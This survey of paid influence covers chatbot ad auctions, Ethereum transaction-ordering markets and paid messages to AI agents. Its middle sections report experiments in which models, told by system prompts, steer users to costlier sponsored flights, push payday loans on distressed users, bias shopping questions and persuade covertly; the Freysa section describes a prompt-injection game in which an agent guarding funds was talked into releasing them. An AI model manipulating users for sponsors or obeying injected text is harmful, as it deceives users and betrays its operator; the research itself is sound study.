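The proof covers the values that advertisers report for a given set of candidates. The candidates depend on descriptions that advertisers also write and could embellish, so Soumalias and colleagues recommend descriptions that are easy to verify. The model can misinterpret even an accurate description. In one of their sample replies, a shop described as selling musical instruments and learning aids became a provider of "apps, software, and games".

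The test of MOSAIC used 50 questions, each with two invented advertisers. With 20 candidate replies to choose from, the auction produced replies close to the theoretical optimum. When the prompt left out the advertisers, the candidates rarely mentioned them, and the auction did not raise the advertisers' rewards.

### One winner at the end

In August 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues returned to single tokens in *Token-Level Advertising*, but moved the payment to the end of the reply. In their Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction, each advertiser starts with a weight based on how much it expects to gain from advertising in this reply. For every token, the mechanism picks an advertiser at random according to the weights, and that advertiser's version of the model writes the token. The weights then shift, by Bayes' rule, towards advertisers whose models were likely to write that token.

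If an airline and a resort have equal weights, and the airline's model gives "flights" a 60% chance while the resort's gives it 20%, then writing "flights" changes the airline's weight to 75% and the resort's to 25%. When the reply is complete, the platform picks one winner in a final random draw, using the weights as probabilities. It turns the winner's name in the text into a link and charges the winner a price based on the whole reply. The other advertisers pay nothing, so no advertiser is charged for only part of a reply.

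An advertiser might still wait to see how the reply develops and then inflate its reports. To stop this, the platform records the value each advertiser has reported for the reply so far. The values the advertiser then reports for the possible next tokens must agree with that record, under a particular kind of weighted average. Liu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is the best policy from every point in the reply onwards, and that the winner never pays more than the advertising is worth to it. They measure welfare much as Soumalias and colleagues do, with a penalty β for straying from the ordinary model. The auction falls short of the best possible welfare by at most β log *n*, where *n* is the number of advertisers, or about 1.1β for three advertisers.

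Few advertisers could calculate a value for every possible next token, so the platform's model reports the values for them. Its estimates of what an ad was worth were off by about 8% on average, whereas the proofs assume exact reports. The proofs cover advertisers who might cheat the platform, but not a platform that inflates the reports it makes on advertisers' behalf, even though the platform collects the payments.

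Liu and colleagues simulated the auction on 1,239 search queries about exercise, holidays and cars, with three advertisers for each topic. A model predicted what each ad would be worth.

| Method | Welfare | Revenue | Reply quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Advertiser Mixture Auction | 0.52 | 0.83 | 66.5 |
| A reply from each advertiser's model, then a second-price auction | 0.51 | 0.75 | 65.6 |
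| MOSAIC | 0.44 | 0.53 | 60.4 |
| An ordinary reply, then a second-price auction | 0.36 | 0.29 | 53.9 |

The new auction earned about 11% more than auctioning off the advertisers' complete replies, but its advantage in welfare was small, and it took 3.5 to 3.9 times as long as generating an ordinary reply. Ordinary replies received the lowest quality scores, probably because the score rewards natural and accurate advertising as well as relevance and fluency. The scores therefore don't show whether users would prefer a reply without ads.

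Only one advertiser can win, but the losers' names can still appear in the reply. When the query was about beach holidays, the reply recommended both Expedia and Tripadvisor, but only Tripadvisor, which won the draw, paid.

An auction can have several winners if each bidder pays for its share of the result. *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to pictures. Each bidder supplies a caption, such as "Nike shoes", and bids for how closely the picture matches it. An image model generates several pictures, weighting each caption in proportion to its bid, and the auction keeps the picture with the highest total value. Honest bidding is only approximately the best strategy under this design. The platform also adds a dummy bidder, whose caption describes what the picture should contain regardless of who pays.

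### The user has no bid

The user is a principal, since the chatbot is answering their question, but none of these text auctions lets them bid. Their interests are represented only by the penalty for straying from the ordinary model. The platform sets that penalty, and earns less when it sets it high. In the music-school example, raising τ from 1 to 4 would cut the recommendation's chance of winning from 88% to 62%, and the school's average payment from 0.33 to 0.12.

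The penalty is also a rough measure of what users want, because it depends on how likely the ordinary model was to write a given text. A reply that recommends a $1,300 flight may be almost as likely as one that recommends a $600 flight, so the two may receive similar penalties even though the user would care about the extra $700.

### Models told to favour a sponsor

A platform can sell influence over a reply without an auction, by telling the model to favour its sponsors. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to such instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the experiments on 12 models and describes the setup in detail. The model works as a booking assistant for a travel site. Its system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, mildly encourages it to favour three sponsoring airlines.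 A user asks for a flight to Mumbai, and the model can choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one on a similar schedule at $500 to $700.

According to the marketing site Goodie, 18 of Wu and colleagues' 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in about 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models could also interrupt a choice the user had already made. FeedBagel's *Study Finds Most AI Chatbots Prioritize Ad Revenue Over User Welfare* reports that GPT-5.1 disrupted purchases with sponsored options 94% of the time.

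Maier and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0%. These rates depend heavily on which model classifies the replies. The 46.9% figure comes from GPT-4o's classifications, but two other models put the rate for the same replies at 65% and 71%.

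They also varied the site's commission and the user's wealth in tests with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. Wu and colleagues had found the same pattern. In an auction, a sponsor who pays more gets more influence, but the size of the commission had little effect on this model. It followed the instruction to favour sponsors mainly when the user could afford the more expensive flight.

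Users can defend themselves with a short request. Maier and colleagues added no more than thirty tokens to the user's message, asking the model to list all the flights in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open-weight models and to zero for the OpenAI models. The table probably explains only part of the drop, because the request also tells the model to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table cut the rates to 2.4% and 6.5%, respectively. Asking the model to act as an independent travel adviser was much less effective, leaving the rates at 20.1% and 16.5%. Instructions from the operator also did less than the table request. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer lowered its rate from 45% to 26%.

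In another test, the system prompt told the models to promote three payday lenders, and the user said they were in financial trouble. The open-weight models promoted a lender or a payday loan in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. Maier and colleagues treat harmful products as an exception to their remedy, arguing that a person who urgently needs money can't compare offers. But they tried the table request only on flights, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on loans.

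Asking for a table also wouldn't help much if the influence came earlier in the conversation. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one model asks a simulated shopper a question, and another uses the answer to recommend one of two products without knowing which is sponsored. Suppose two pairs of headphones have equal battery life, but one is more comfortable and the other is better in some other respect. If the first model asks whether comfort or battery life matters more, a shopper who cares most about that other feature may truthfully answer "comfort" and end up with the wrong pair.

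Li told GPT-6 Sol, the model that asked the questions, to do this. The sponsored product's share rose from 40% to 70% across 40 cases. Twelve of the recommendations became worse for the shopper and none became better. But when Li told the model only to stay helpful and that the platform would benefit from one product, no recommendation changed. Wu and colleagues' mild encouragement worked on most of their models, so the newer model may be less responsive to such prompts, or questions may be harder to bias than recommendations.

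### Persuading people to choose sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments with a total of 2,012 people, who each picked an eBook to receive. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The chats used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the results were similar for each.

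| How the site promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in a chatbot's list, neutrally described | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

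The detection score is the share of the books a person identified as promoted that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Labels roughly doubled the score but barely affected what people chose, and the 5.7-point difference in choices between the labelled and unlabelled versions wasn't statistically significant. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, though it still did much better than placement alone.

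It's less clear that the persuasion hurt anyone. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. But the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. A real sponsor may be paying because people wouldn't choose its product on merit, or, like the airlines in the flight experiments, may charge twice as much.

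### Ads beside the answer

Token auctions and MOSAIC are still research designs, and commercial chatbot advertising is simpler. Liu and colleagues describe the format used in ChatGPT Go, Baidu and AI Overviews (the summaries in Google's search results) as a sponsored card below the reply. Maier and colleagues report that Google extended advertising to AI Overviews on desktop computers in May 2025, and to eleven more countries by December. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and revenue reportedly reached an annual rate of about $100 million within six weeks.

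With a card, the advertiser buys space next to the answer, and the answer's wording can stay the same. Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that keeping the wording the same matters a great deal. Moving sponsored books to the front of a chatbot's list had little effect, while letting the chatbot argue for them had a large one. They didn't test cards, but a card seems closer to placement than to persuasion.

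Showing ads only in cards doesn't guarantee that the answer is independent, because a company could still train its model to steer conversations towards topics that sell. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises the question of how users could trust a model to put accuracy before profit if its developer had trained it to earn advertising revenue.

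Ranking instructions by role, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* does, would not be enough to keep advertisers out of the answer either. If a developer puts an advertiser's request into the system prompt, the request has the developer's authority. The airlines in the flight experiments reached the model this way.

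## Ethereum block builders selling the order of transactions

Auctions for a chatbot's words are mostly still designs, but traders have been buying positions in Ethereum's list of transactions for years. Ethereum is a blockchain on which people trade digital tokens through smart contracts. Every 12 seconds, it selects one of the computers that maintain it, called *validators*, to propose the next block, an ordered list of transactions. Whoever writes the list chooses which transactions to include and in what order. Ethereum's rules barely restrict these choices, so both can be sold.

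The order of transactions is worth money because many trades go through a pool, a smart contract that holds two tokens and sets their price by how much of each it has left. Each purchase of a token raises its price for the next buyer. *Maximal extractable value*, or MEV, is the profit someone can make by including, excluding or reordering transactions in a block. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea as "miner extractable value", because miners wrote Ethereum's blocks then.

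### Bidding wars in public

In 2018, traders bought their place in the transaction order through transaction fees. Ethereum charges for each unit of computation, called gas, and miners put the transactions with the highest gas price first. Pending transactions waited in a public queue, the *mempool*, so a bot could see a rival going after the same profit and offer a higher gas price.

On 15 November 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens from a seller on the same exchange for 0.14 ether (ETH, Ethereum's currency) and sell them to this person for 0.93 ETH, a gain of 0.79 ETH or about $267. Two bots competed for the trade, starting at about 25 gwei (billionths of an ether) per unit of gas and raising their bids dozens of times. A miner included the bids they had reached after about five seconds,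 134.02 and 133.76 gwei. The winner paid $5.13 in fees. The loser's trade failed because the offer had gone, but it still paid about $1.50. Both bots kept bidding for another eight seconds, up to 8,856 gwei, but those bids had no effect.

This is close to an all-pay contest, except that the loser pays only part of its bid. Daian and colleagues estimated that such simple opportunities brought in at least $6 million. The winning bot kept a median of 65% of the revenue, and most opportunities attracted only one bot. Daian and colleagues were more worried about miners. If an old block contained enough MEV, miners could profit by rewriting the chain's history and taking the money themselves, which would make the ledger less secure.

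### From a trade to a finished block

Ethereum validators now mostly leave building blocks to specialists, an arrangement called *proposer-builder separation*. It runs on MEV-Boost, a program that isn't part of the Ethereum protocol. ChainSafe's *Lodestar's Proposal for Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade (EIP-7732 & FOCIL)* puts the share of blocks made this way at about 90%.

*Searchers* run bots that look for profitable positions in the transaction order around users' trades. They send *builders* bundles, which are short sequences of transactions with a payment attached to each bundle. Builders combine bundles and ordinary transactions into blocks, then bid to have their block used. A go-between called a *relay* passes the bids to the proposer, the validator whose turn it is to propose a block. The relay hides each block's contents until the proposer has committed to one, so that the proposer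 can't copy the searchers' trades. The proposer takes the highest bid, and the winning builder pays the proposer that amount.

Suppose a searcher offers 0.04 ETH for a bundle, and the other transactions carry 0.06 ETH in fees. If two builders have all these transactions, each can bid up to 0.10 ETH, and competition pushes the winning bid close to that. If the searcher sends the bundle to only one builder, the other can't bid more than 0.06 ETH. The favoured builder then wins with 0.061 ETH and keeps 0.039 ETH. *Boost+* (2026) describes research that found that such exclusive deals help builders tied to searchers and reduce proposers' profits. Even so, proposers have received about 90% of the profits, according to research cited in *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field.

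A builder chooses much as the mapping agent does, by adding up the payments for each possible block and picking the one with the largest total. But the mapping agent worked for a volunteer who cared about the map, while a builder works for its owner and not for the users whose trades it arranges.

### One sandwich trade

In a *sandwich trade*, a searcher buys a token just before someone else's purchase and sells it just after. *The Marginal Effects of Ethereum Network MEV Transaction Re-Ordering* (2025) gives an example from 10 May 2025, when a trader wanted to spend 0.83 ETH on a token called RATO.

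| Position in block | Who | Pays | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Searcher | 1.587 ETH | 319.5 million RATO |
| 11 | Trader | 0.830 ETH | 157.4 million RATO |
| 12 | Searcher | 319.5 million RATO | 1.642 ETH |

The searcher's purchase raised the price, and the trader's raised it further. The searcher then sold the same tokens for 0.055 ETH more than it had paid, a gain of about $128 before any payment for the position.

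*The Marginal Effects* estimates that the trader would otherwise have received 167.1 million RATO. That is probably too low, because it uses the searcher's average price, and the searcher's larger order moved the price more than the trader's alone would have. Pools of this type keep the product of their two reserves constant, apart from a 0.3% fee. The three trades are consistent with a pool that began with about 39 ETH and 8.19 billion RATO, where the trader's order alone would have bought about 170.3 million RATO. By that calculation, the sandwich cost the trader 12.9 million RATO, worth about 0.06 ETH, or nearly 8% of the purchase.

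The trader had paid an ordinary fee to get into the block, but had no part in the sale of the positions around the order. Nobody charged the searcher for the harm to the trader.

The trader might even have won a fair auction. The trader's loss was slightly larger than the searcher's gain, because the searcher also paid fees to the pool on both trades. So the trader could have offered a little more than the searcher to have the order left alone. That outcome would be efficient under Bernheim and Whinston's result, but the trader would have spent almost all of the 0.06 ETH to avoid losing it.

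### Where the money comes from

*No Place to Hide* (Heimbach, Solmaz et al., 2026) counts 1.79 million sandwich attacks on public Ethereum trades between July 2023 and June 2026, with a median profit of around $10. The daily number has dropped sharply since late 2024.

Most MEV now seems to come from arbitrage between Ethereum's pools and ordinary exchanges run by companies. When the price of ether jumps on one of those exchanges, a searcher can buy from a pool that still offers the old price. *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai, 2026) estimates that MEV from one large pool was about $2,030 a day in September 2025. Arbitrage with outside exchanges made up $1,454 of that, according to the paper's model, while sandwiches earned $414 and arbitrage between pools earned $136.

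Ladóczki and colleagues call such arbitrage benign, since it keeps pool prices in line with the wider market. But the searcher profits at the expense of the people who deposited their tokens in the pool, because they are selling at an out-of-date price.

### A few builders

*SoK* cites one study in which two builders produced over 85% of blocks, and another in which three produced about 80% between October 2023 and March 2024. In Heimbach and colleagues' figures for November 2025 to April 2026, Titan built 47.7% of blocks, BuilderNet's three operators together built 24.5%, and Quasar built 15.0%, for a total of about 87%. Binance's blockchain has a comparable market, and *MEV in Binance Builder* (2026) found that two builders made over 87% of its blocks.

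Searchers want their bundles in the winning block, so they send them to builders that win often, and those builders can then bid more. Separating block building from validating was supposed to stop validators from becoming concentrated, and it may have helped, because a small validator can now sell its turn to the same builders as a large one. But it moved the concentration to the builders. ChainSafe points out that builders can dictate what goes into a block, so a handful of companies could keep someone's transaction out.

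### Private trades and rebates

Users can avoid the public queue by sending their trades directly to builders. Heimbach and colleagues found that the public share of trades fell from 60% in mid-2023 to below 20% by mid-2026. Over those three years, they identified 30,607 sandwiches of private trades by seven bots that probably all belong to one operator. The bots made $622,358 and kept $254,566 after fees. The count covers only bots that specialise in private trades, but 30,607 is so far below 1.79 million that sending trades privately almost certainly protects users.

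Sending a trade privately does not always protect it from sandwich attacks. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) found 2,932 sandwich attacks on private trades in November and December 2024, which cost users $409,237 and earned the attackers $293,786. Heimbach and colleagues found no builder whose blocks held clearly more than their share of the attacks, although builders were the obvious suspects because they can read private trades.

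They found a stronger link with rebates. A large trade often leaves a pool's price different from the price in other markets, and a searcher can profit by trading immediately after it without worsening the user's price. In an *order-flow auction*, searchers bid for that position and the user gets part of the winning bid as a rebate. The operator rejects any bid to trade ahead of the user, however high it is. But searchers need some information about the trade to bid, and that information can also help them attack it.

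The auctions handle this risk differently. MEV-Share gives searchers partial hints and a scrambled identifier. MEVBlocker mixes real trades with decoys and removes some details. A searcher who watches both can tell the real trades from the decoys by scrambling MEVBlocker's identifiers in the same way and looking for matches. Blink shows full details to searchers it has approved and relies on them not to misuse the information.

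Of the trades caught in these private sandwiches, 62.7% had gone through at least one auction. That doesn't prove the auctions leaked them, since the records are incomplete and some trades were probably caught by accident. The rebates were also a poor reason to take the risk, because only 484 of the 31,259 victims whose trades Heimbach and colleagues could check had created a direct opportunity for a follow-up trade that was clearly profitable after fees.

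### Hiding trades until the order is settled

Encryption could remove the need to trust anyone with the details of a trade. Users would submit encrypted trades, and the network would decrypt them only after the builder had fixed their order. Some newer systems get a similar effect from secure hardware, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner can't read. According to *Boost+*, two cheaper networks built on top of Ethereum, Base and Unichain, have adopted software that keeps both the queue and the block building inside such hardware.

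Traders who keep their transactions secret can still be exploited if they trade predictably. In early 2025, three accounts on Base sold similar amounts of ether for another token about every two minutes, more than 230 times. Heimbach and colleagues found a bot that placed its purchases and sales in the neighbouring blocks, apparently without seeing the trades in advance. It made a profit only 51% of the time and earned $206 in total, so guessing when trades will happen seems to be much less profitable than seeing them in advance.

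### Selling a head start on Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a *rollup*, a network that processes transactions separately from Ethereum and records the results there. A single computer, the sequencer, handles transactions in order of arrival and keeps its queue private, so traders used to compete on speed. In April 2025, Arbitrum began selling a time advantage through a system called Timeboost, partly to end that race and partly to collect some of the money.

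Timeboost holds a sealed second-price auction for every minute. The winner's transactions go straight to the sequencer, and everyone else's wait an extra 200 milliseconds. *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (Messias and Torres, 2025) covers 494,608 of these auctions, with data that now run to April 2026. Three companies won 99.74% of them: the trading firms Selini Capital and Wintermute, and Kairos, a service that buys whole minutes of access and resells it one transaction at a time.

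The auctions raised 2,442.84 ETH, about $7.1 million, for the organisation that governs Arbitrum. The winner of each auction paid the second-highest bid, so the price depended on having a serious rival, and the median round had only two bids. Early in 2026, Kairos introduced a service designed for the kind of arbitrage that Selini and Wintermute do. The two firms appear to have started buying access from Kairos instead of bidding against each other, and the average price of a minute fell to $5.65, from between $10 and $30.

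Timeboost didn't reduce failed transactions much either. They fell from 13.83% to 12.61% of all Arbitrum transactions, but 30% of fast-lane transactions failed. Kairos had the highest failure rate among the main buyers, at 40.8%. In one block, it sent six customers' transactions that would each have succeeded alone. The first two succeeded and the other four failed, probably because Kairos hadn't checked whether they could all succeed together.

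### What Ethereum had adopted by December 2026

Ethereum's protocol still doesn't separate proposers from builders. The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, would add this separation through a proposal called EIP-7732. Today a builder and a proposer need a relay they both trust, as ethereum.org explains in *Glamsterdam*. Under the proposal, the protocol itself would enforce the builder's bid.

The upgrade went live on Sepolia, a test network, on 6 October 2026. The Ethereum Foundation's *Protocol Announcements* (2026) then announced that a second test, on the Hoodi network, was postponed. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) reports that the new date for Hoodi is 15 December and that developers haven't decided when the main network will follow.

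Ethereum's developers have disagreed about whether the change is worth making. Sigma Prime's *The case against EIP-7732 for Glamsterdam* argues that the change isn't urgent, but accepts that it would help Ethereum process more transactions by giving validators more time. *Glamsterdam's Hidden Gem* supports the proposal but concedes that it can't remove every incentive to use outside relays. Under the proposal, the highest bid would still decide the order of transactions.

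FOCIL is a main feature of the upgrade after that, Hegotá, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Checkpoint #9* (2026). It would let validators require a block to include certain transactions, which would weaken builders' power to exclude people's transactions. It wouldn't stop a sandwich, because a builder could still put other trades around one it has to include. Neither of these features encrypts pending trades.

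### Did open auctions replace something worse?

Defenders of these auctions argue that traders will pay for position under any rules, so an open sale is better than bidding wars and secret deals with block builders.

The evidence on bidding wars mostly favors private bundle markets. When a bundle loses, the builder leaves it out, so the searcher pays nothing and the failed bid takes up no space. *There Will Be Spam* (2026) found that about 87% of the Ethereum trading-bot transactions that had no effect came from bots that mostly used the public queue instead of the private bundle market. Rollups generally lack such a market, and *When Priority Fails* (2025) found that over 80% of their failed transactions were trades it attributes to arbitrage bots, which send many duplicates instead of offering higher fees. *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) instead attributes the failures on Base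 to bots racing to buy newly listed tokens, but those bots also send speculative transactions in the hope that one arrives in time.

The claim about secret deals is weaker, because more than half of Ethereum's trades now go through private routes and searchers can still make exclusive deals with builders. Anyone can enter the auction between builders, but a newcomer without such deals has little to bid with.

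Open competition among attackers can also cut their profits without returning any money to the victims. Ethereum occasionally discards a block that arrives too late, which exposes the private trades inside it. Some of those trades then appear in the public queue, where many bots can attack them, while others are visible only to bots that watch discarded blocks. Heimbach and colleagues found that the median sandwich attack earned $37 after fees when the trade stayed out of the public queue, and one cent when the trade appeared there. Fees took 11% of the attackers' gross profit in the first group and 76% in the second, so competition had moved most of the profit to the people who sell positions.

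Other blockchains suggest what happens without a public sale, although differences in trading volume make them hard to compare. Tron orders transactions by arrival time, and bots there still carried out 38,567 sandwiches in three years, probably by being faster than their victims. On Solana, the company Jito shut down a service that let traders see pending transactions. Sandwiches peaked at 125,000 a day just before the shutdown, but still averaged 46,000 a day between June 2024 and early 2025. Attackers on Solana made $383 million over the three years and kept 90% of it. So the defenders are right that attacks can continue in private after a public channel is removed.

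Arbitrum is the best counterexample. Heimbach and colleagues found no persistent sandwich attackers there, and *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) likewise found that most apparent sandwiches on rollups with private queues were accidents that earned about nothing. Timeboost's winners buy a 200-millisecond head start but can't see anyone else's pending trades, so they have little to sandwich. This protection requires every user to trust the one operator who can see the queue.

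## Paid messages to Freysa and Neuro-sama

A trader who buys Arbitrum's head start gets it for a full minute, however they use it. Someone who pays to message a conversational agent gets less, because the agent only has to read the message and the payer still has to persuade it. Two well-known agents have accepted such payments. Freysa guarded a pool of money while people paid to argue for its release, and Neuro-sama is an AI entertainer whose viewers pay to have their messages noticed.

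### Freysa's rising fee

Freysa was a language model that controlled a pool of cryptocurrency on the Base blockchain. Its developers launched it on 22 November 2024 with instructions never to send the money to anyone. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and a player who got it to approve a transfer would win the whole pool.

The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that the first message to Freysa cost $10 and that the fee rose by 0.78% per message up to a maximum of $4,500. At that rate, the fee doubled about every 89 messages, reaching about $22 for the 100th message and $222 for the 400th. The game added 70% of every fee to the prize pool. Half of the remaining 30% went back to players and half to future rounds, according to answers emailed in Freysa's name and reported in The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive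 to humans'*.

In all, 195 people sent 482 messages, and the first 481 failed. The last one led Freysa to misread what its transfer function was for, and it released $47,316.05. The fee had reached $449.22 by then. The formula gives about $420, and the difference is probably because players paid in ether, whose dollar price was changing.

In *0xfreysa/agent*, the programmer Willison describes the game as a prompt injection challenge with a financial incentive. Prompt injection means writing text that gets a model to follow the writer's instructions instead of its own. Willison is generally sceptical of such challenges when the organisers hide the model's instructions, but Freysa's instructions and code were public. Players could rehearse on a copy without paying the fee, although they couldn't be sure that the copy matched the original, because the published material didn't identify the exact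 model.

### Each failure raised the prize

A rising fee looks like protection, since every attempt costs more than the one before. But Freysa's prize rose along with the fee.

By the time a message costs $400, earlier players have paid $50,000 in fees, of which $35,000 has gone into the pool. SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's published code, puts the starting pool at $3,000, so the prize is $38,000. A player who cares only about the expected return should pay if the chance of success is above 400/38,000, or 1.05%. If the attempt fails, the next player's fee is $3.12 higher and the prize is $280 higher.

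More generally, when the next fee is *F* dollars, the pool holds

3,000 + 0.7 × (*F* − 10) / 0.0078

dollars, which is always more than 89 times the fee. The chance of success that makes a message worth buying therefore never exceeds about 1.1%, no matter how many attempts have failed. If the fee had reached its $4,500 maximum, it would have stopped rising while each failure added another $3,150 to the prize, and the required chance would have started to fall.

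The developers told Freysa to protect the money in the pool, but they added most of the message fees to it, so paid messages increased the reward for getting Freysa to disobey. Freysa lost the whole pool through a single mistake, after refusing the other 481 of 482 messages, a record that would be good for many tasks.

Some players may also have paid for messages that they didn't expect to persuade Freysa. ForkLog reports that a timer started at the 150th message and restarted with each new one. If it ran out, the last person to send a message would get a larger share of the pool than anyone else. SourcePulse says the timer was set to start at 1,500 attempts. If so, it never started, because the game ended long before that.

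*AI Bot Freysa Manipulated to Transfer $47K Prize Pool*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classes the transfer as an incident that harmed property. That seems a little harsh for a game in which every player was trying to cause the transfer. The same payment rule would be much more serious if the agent guarded a company's bank account.

### Later rounds

The developers changed the rules in the next two rounds, which they called Acts II and III.

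| Round | Share of fees added to the pool | Maximum fee | Prize won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act I | 70% | $4,500 | $47,316 |
| Act II | 70% | $20 | $12,920 |
| Act III | 80% | $200 | $20,843 |

According to the emailed answers, the maximum was $20 because the cost of Act I had scared many people away. But a low maximum makes an attack cheap compared with the prize. At the end of Act II, a player needed at most a 0.15% chance of winning to break even, about a sixth of the chance needed at the end of Act I. Someone won Act II with a method similar to the first winner's.

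In Act III, players had to get Freysa to say "I love you" within a five-message conversation. The developers hid its instructions at first and revealed them over seven days. They also added a second AI to screen messages for manipulation, according to Lao Dong's *Strange AI flirting contest with thousands of dollars in prizes*, but a player still won.

Act IV, in February 2025, charged for entry instead of for messages. For about 0.1 ETH, a player got an AI "twin" that represented them for 18 days on a private social network. Bankless' *Freysa Act IV* reported over 1,200 twins and a prize pool of more than $200,000. Twins earned points mainly for their influence on other twins. Players could only watch, though some looked for indirect ways to steer their twins, such as rewriting a twin's profile to change how it posted.

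Players paid roughly the same to enter but did not have equal influence, because they also earned points for bringing in others. People with large followings took an early lead, and many players complained. The twins also voted in polls, paying half of their daily allowance into a shared pot for each vote. The game first rewarded twins that voted with the majority. The developers then switched the reward to the minority, which gave the twins a reason to take unpopular positions while the price of a vote stayed the same.

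### Paying to steer Neuro-sama

Freysa's players all wanted the one thing its instructions told it to refuse, while Neuro-sama's viewers want many small things, most of which it can do without harming anyone.

The programmer known as Vedal built Neuro-sama in 2018 to play a rhythm game, and later gave it an animated character and the ability to talk with viewers. It performs on the streaming site Twitch, where viewers type into a chat beside the video and can support the channel with monthly subscriptions. According to Tubefilter's *It’s happening* (2026), it was the site's most-subscribed streamer by January 2026, with over 160,000 active subscriptions, while the human streamer it overtook had about 74,000. Viewers can also pay for a single message, which appears prominently so that the streamer sees it.

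Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, studied what these payments are for. They surveyed 334 fans, interviewed 12, and analysed the chat from eight of Neuro-sama's streams. They compared these with 14 streams by Filian and Camila, human streamers with a similar style who also perform through animated characters.

Neuro-sama's chat received 550,628 messages in 20.6 hours, or more than seven a second, which is too many for any performer to answer. There were 838 paid messages, or about one every 90 seconds, which a performer could manage.

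Ye and colleagues used a language model to classify each paid message based on the minute of video around it. A message counted as "proactive" if the sender was trying to direct the show, for example with a question or a command, and as "reactive" if the sender was commenting on something that had already happened. A researcher checked 50 classifications and agreed with all of them. Of the messages to Neuro-sama, 85% were proactive, while over half of those to the human streamers were reactive. In one case, Neuro-sama was talking about its memory when a viewer paid to ask what it remembered about them. Neuro-sama then began a segment in which it asked viewers for their birthdays and "remembered" them.

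About 42% of survey respondents had paid at some point. By contrast with the messages themselves, their most common stated reasons were affection for Neuro-sama (81% of payers) and support for Vedal's work (77%). The two results are compatible, since a fan can pay out of affection and use the message to ask a question. But the stated reasons would have poorly predicted what payers wanted the agent to do next.

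Ye and colleagues conclude that payment buys control over what the AI does. Their evidence is weaker here than on what viewers want, because the classification covers what senders asked for, not how often they got it. Viewers who didn't pay also tried to steer the AI. Questions and commands were the largest category in Neuro-sama's ordinary chat, at 26% of messages, whereas general reactions dominated the human streamers' chats. So viewers seem to want to steer because the streamer is an AI, and money mainly affects whose attempt gets noticed.

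In Neuro-sama's chat, 1.59% of people paid for a message, compared with 1.18% and 0.83% for the two human streamers. Ye and colleagues found that Neuro-sama's income was also spread more evenly across streams. On a scale where 0 means every stream earned the same and 1 means a single stream earned everything, Neuro-sama scored 0.24 and the human streamers 0.35 and 0.41. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a constant demand for interaction, but with only one AI and two humans, the difference could easily come from the individual performers.

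They also warn that viewers with little money could lose their say, and recommend that AI streamers keep answering some free messages. Design Observer (2026) describes a similar problem on a shared digital artboard meant to show the work of many human creators. Neuro-sama's fans bought most of the space, leaving less room for others, and filled it with pictures of Neuro-sama and its AI twin.

The payers have no authority over Neuro-sama. Vedal decides what it can do. He once took away a metal-pipe sound effect because Neuro-sama used it too much, according to a fan whose account appears in Tubefilter. A viewer could presumably have paid to ask for the sound again, but the payment wouldn't have restored it.

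### What people buy from human streamers

If most paid messages to human streamers don't try to direct the show, the payers may want a response from the streamer or status in front of the other viewers. People who want a response should tip less when the audience is large, because more people are competing for the streamer's attention, while people who want status should tip more, because more people are watching.

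Lu, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Do Larger Audiences Generate Greater Revenues Under Pay What You Want?*, tested this on a Chinese platform by adding fake viewers to the audience figure that streams displayed. They added an average of two a minute to some broadcasters' streams, four a minute to others, and none to a third group. Each extra viewer raised tips by about 0.01 yuan a minute, or 1% of the average. Part of the increase came from real viewers attracted by the larger audience. The average tip per viewer mostly rose as well, which suggests that status matters more than getting a response. The benefit shrank as audiences grew, and above 567 displayed viewers, an extra viewer reduced tips.

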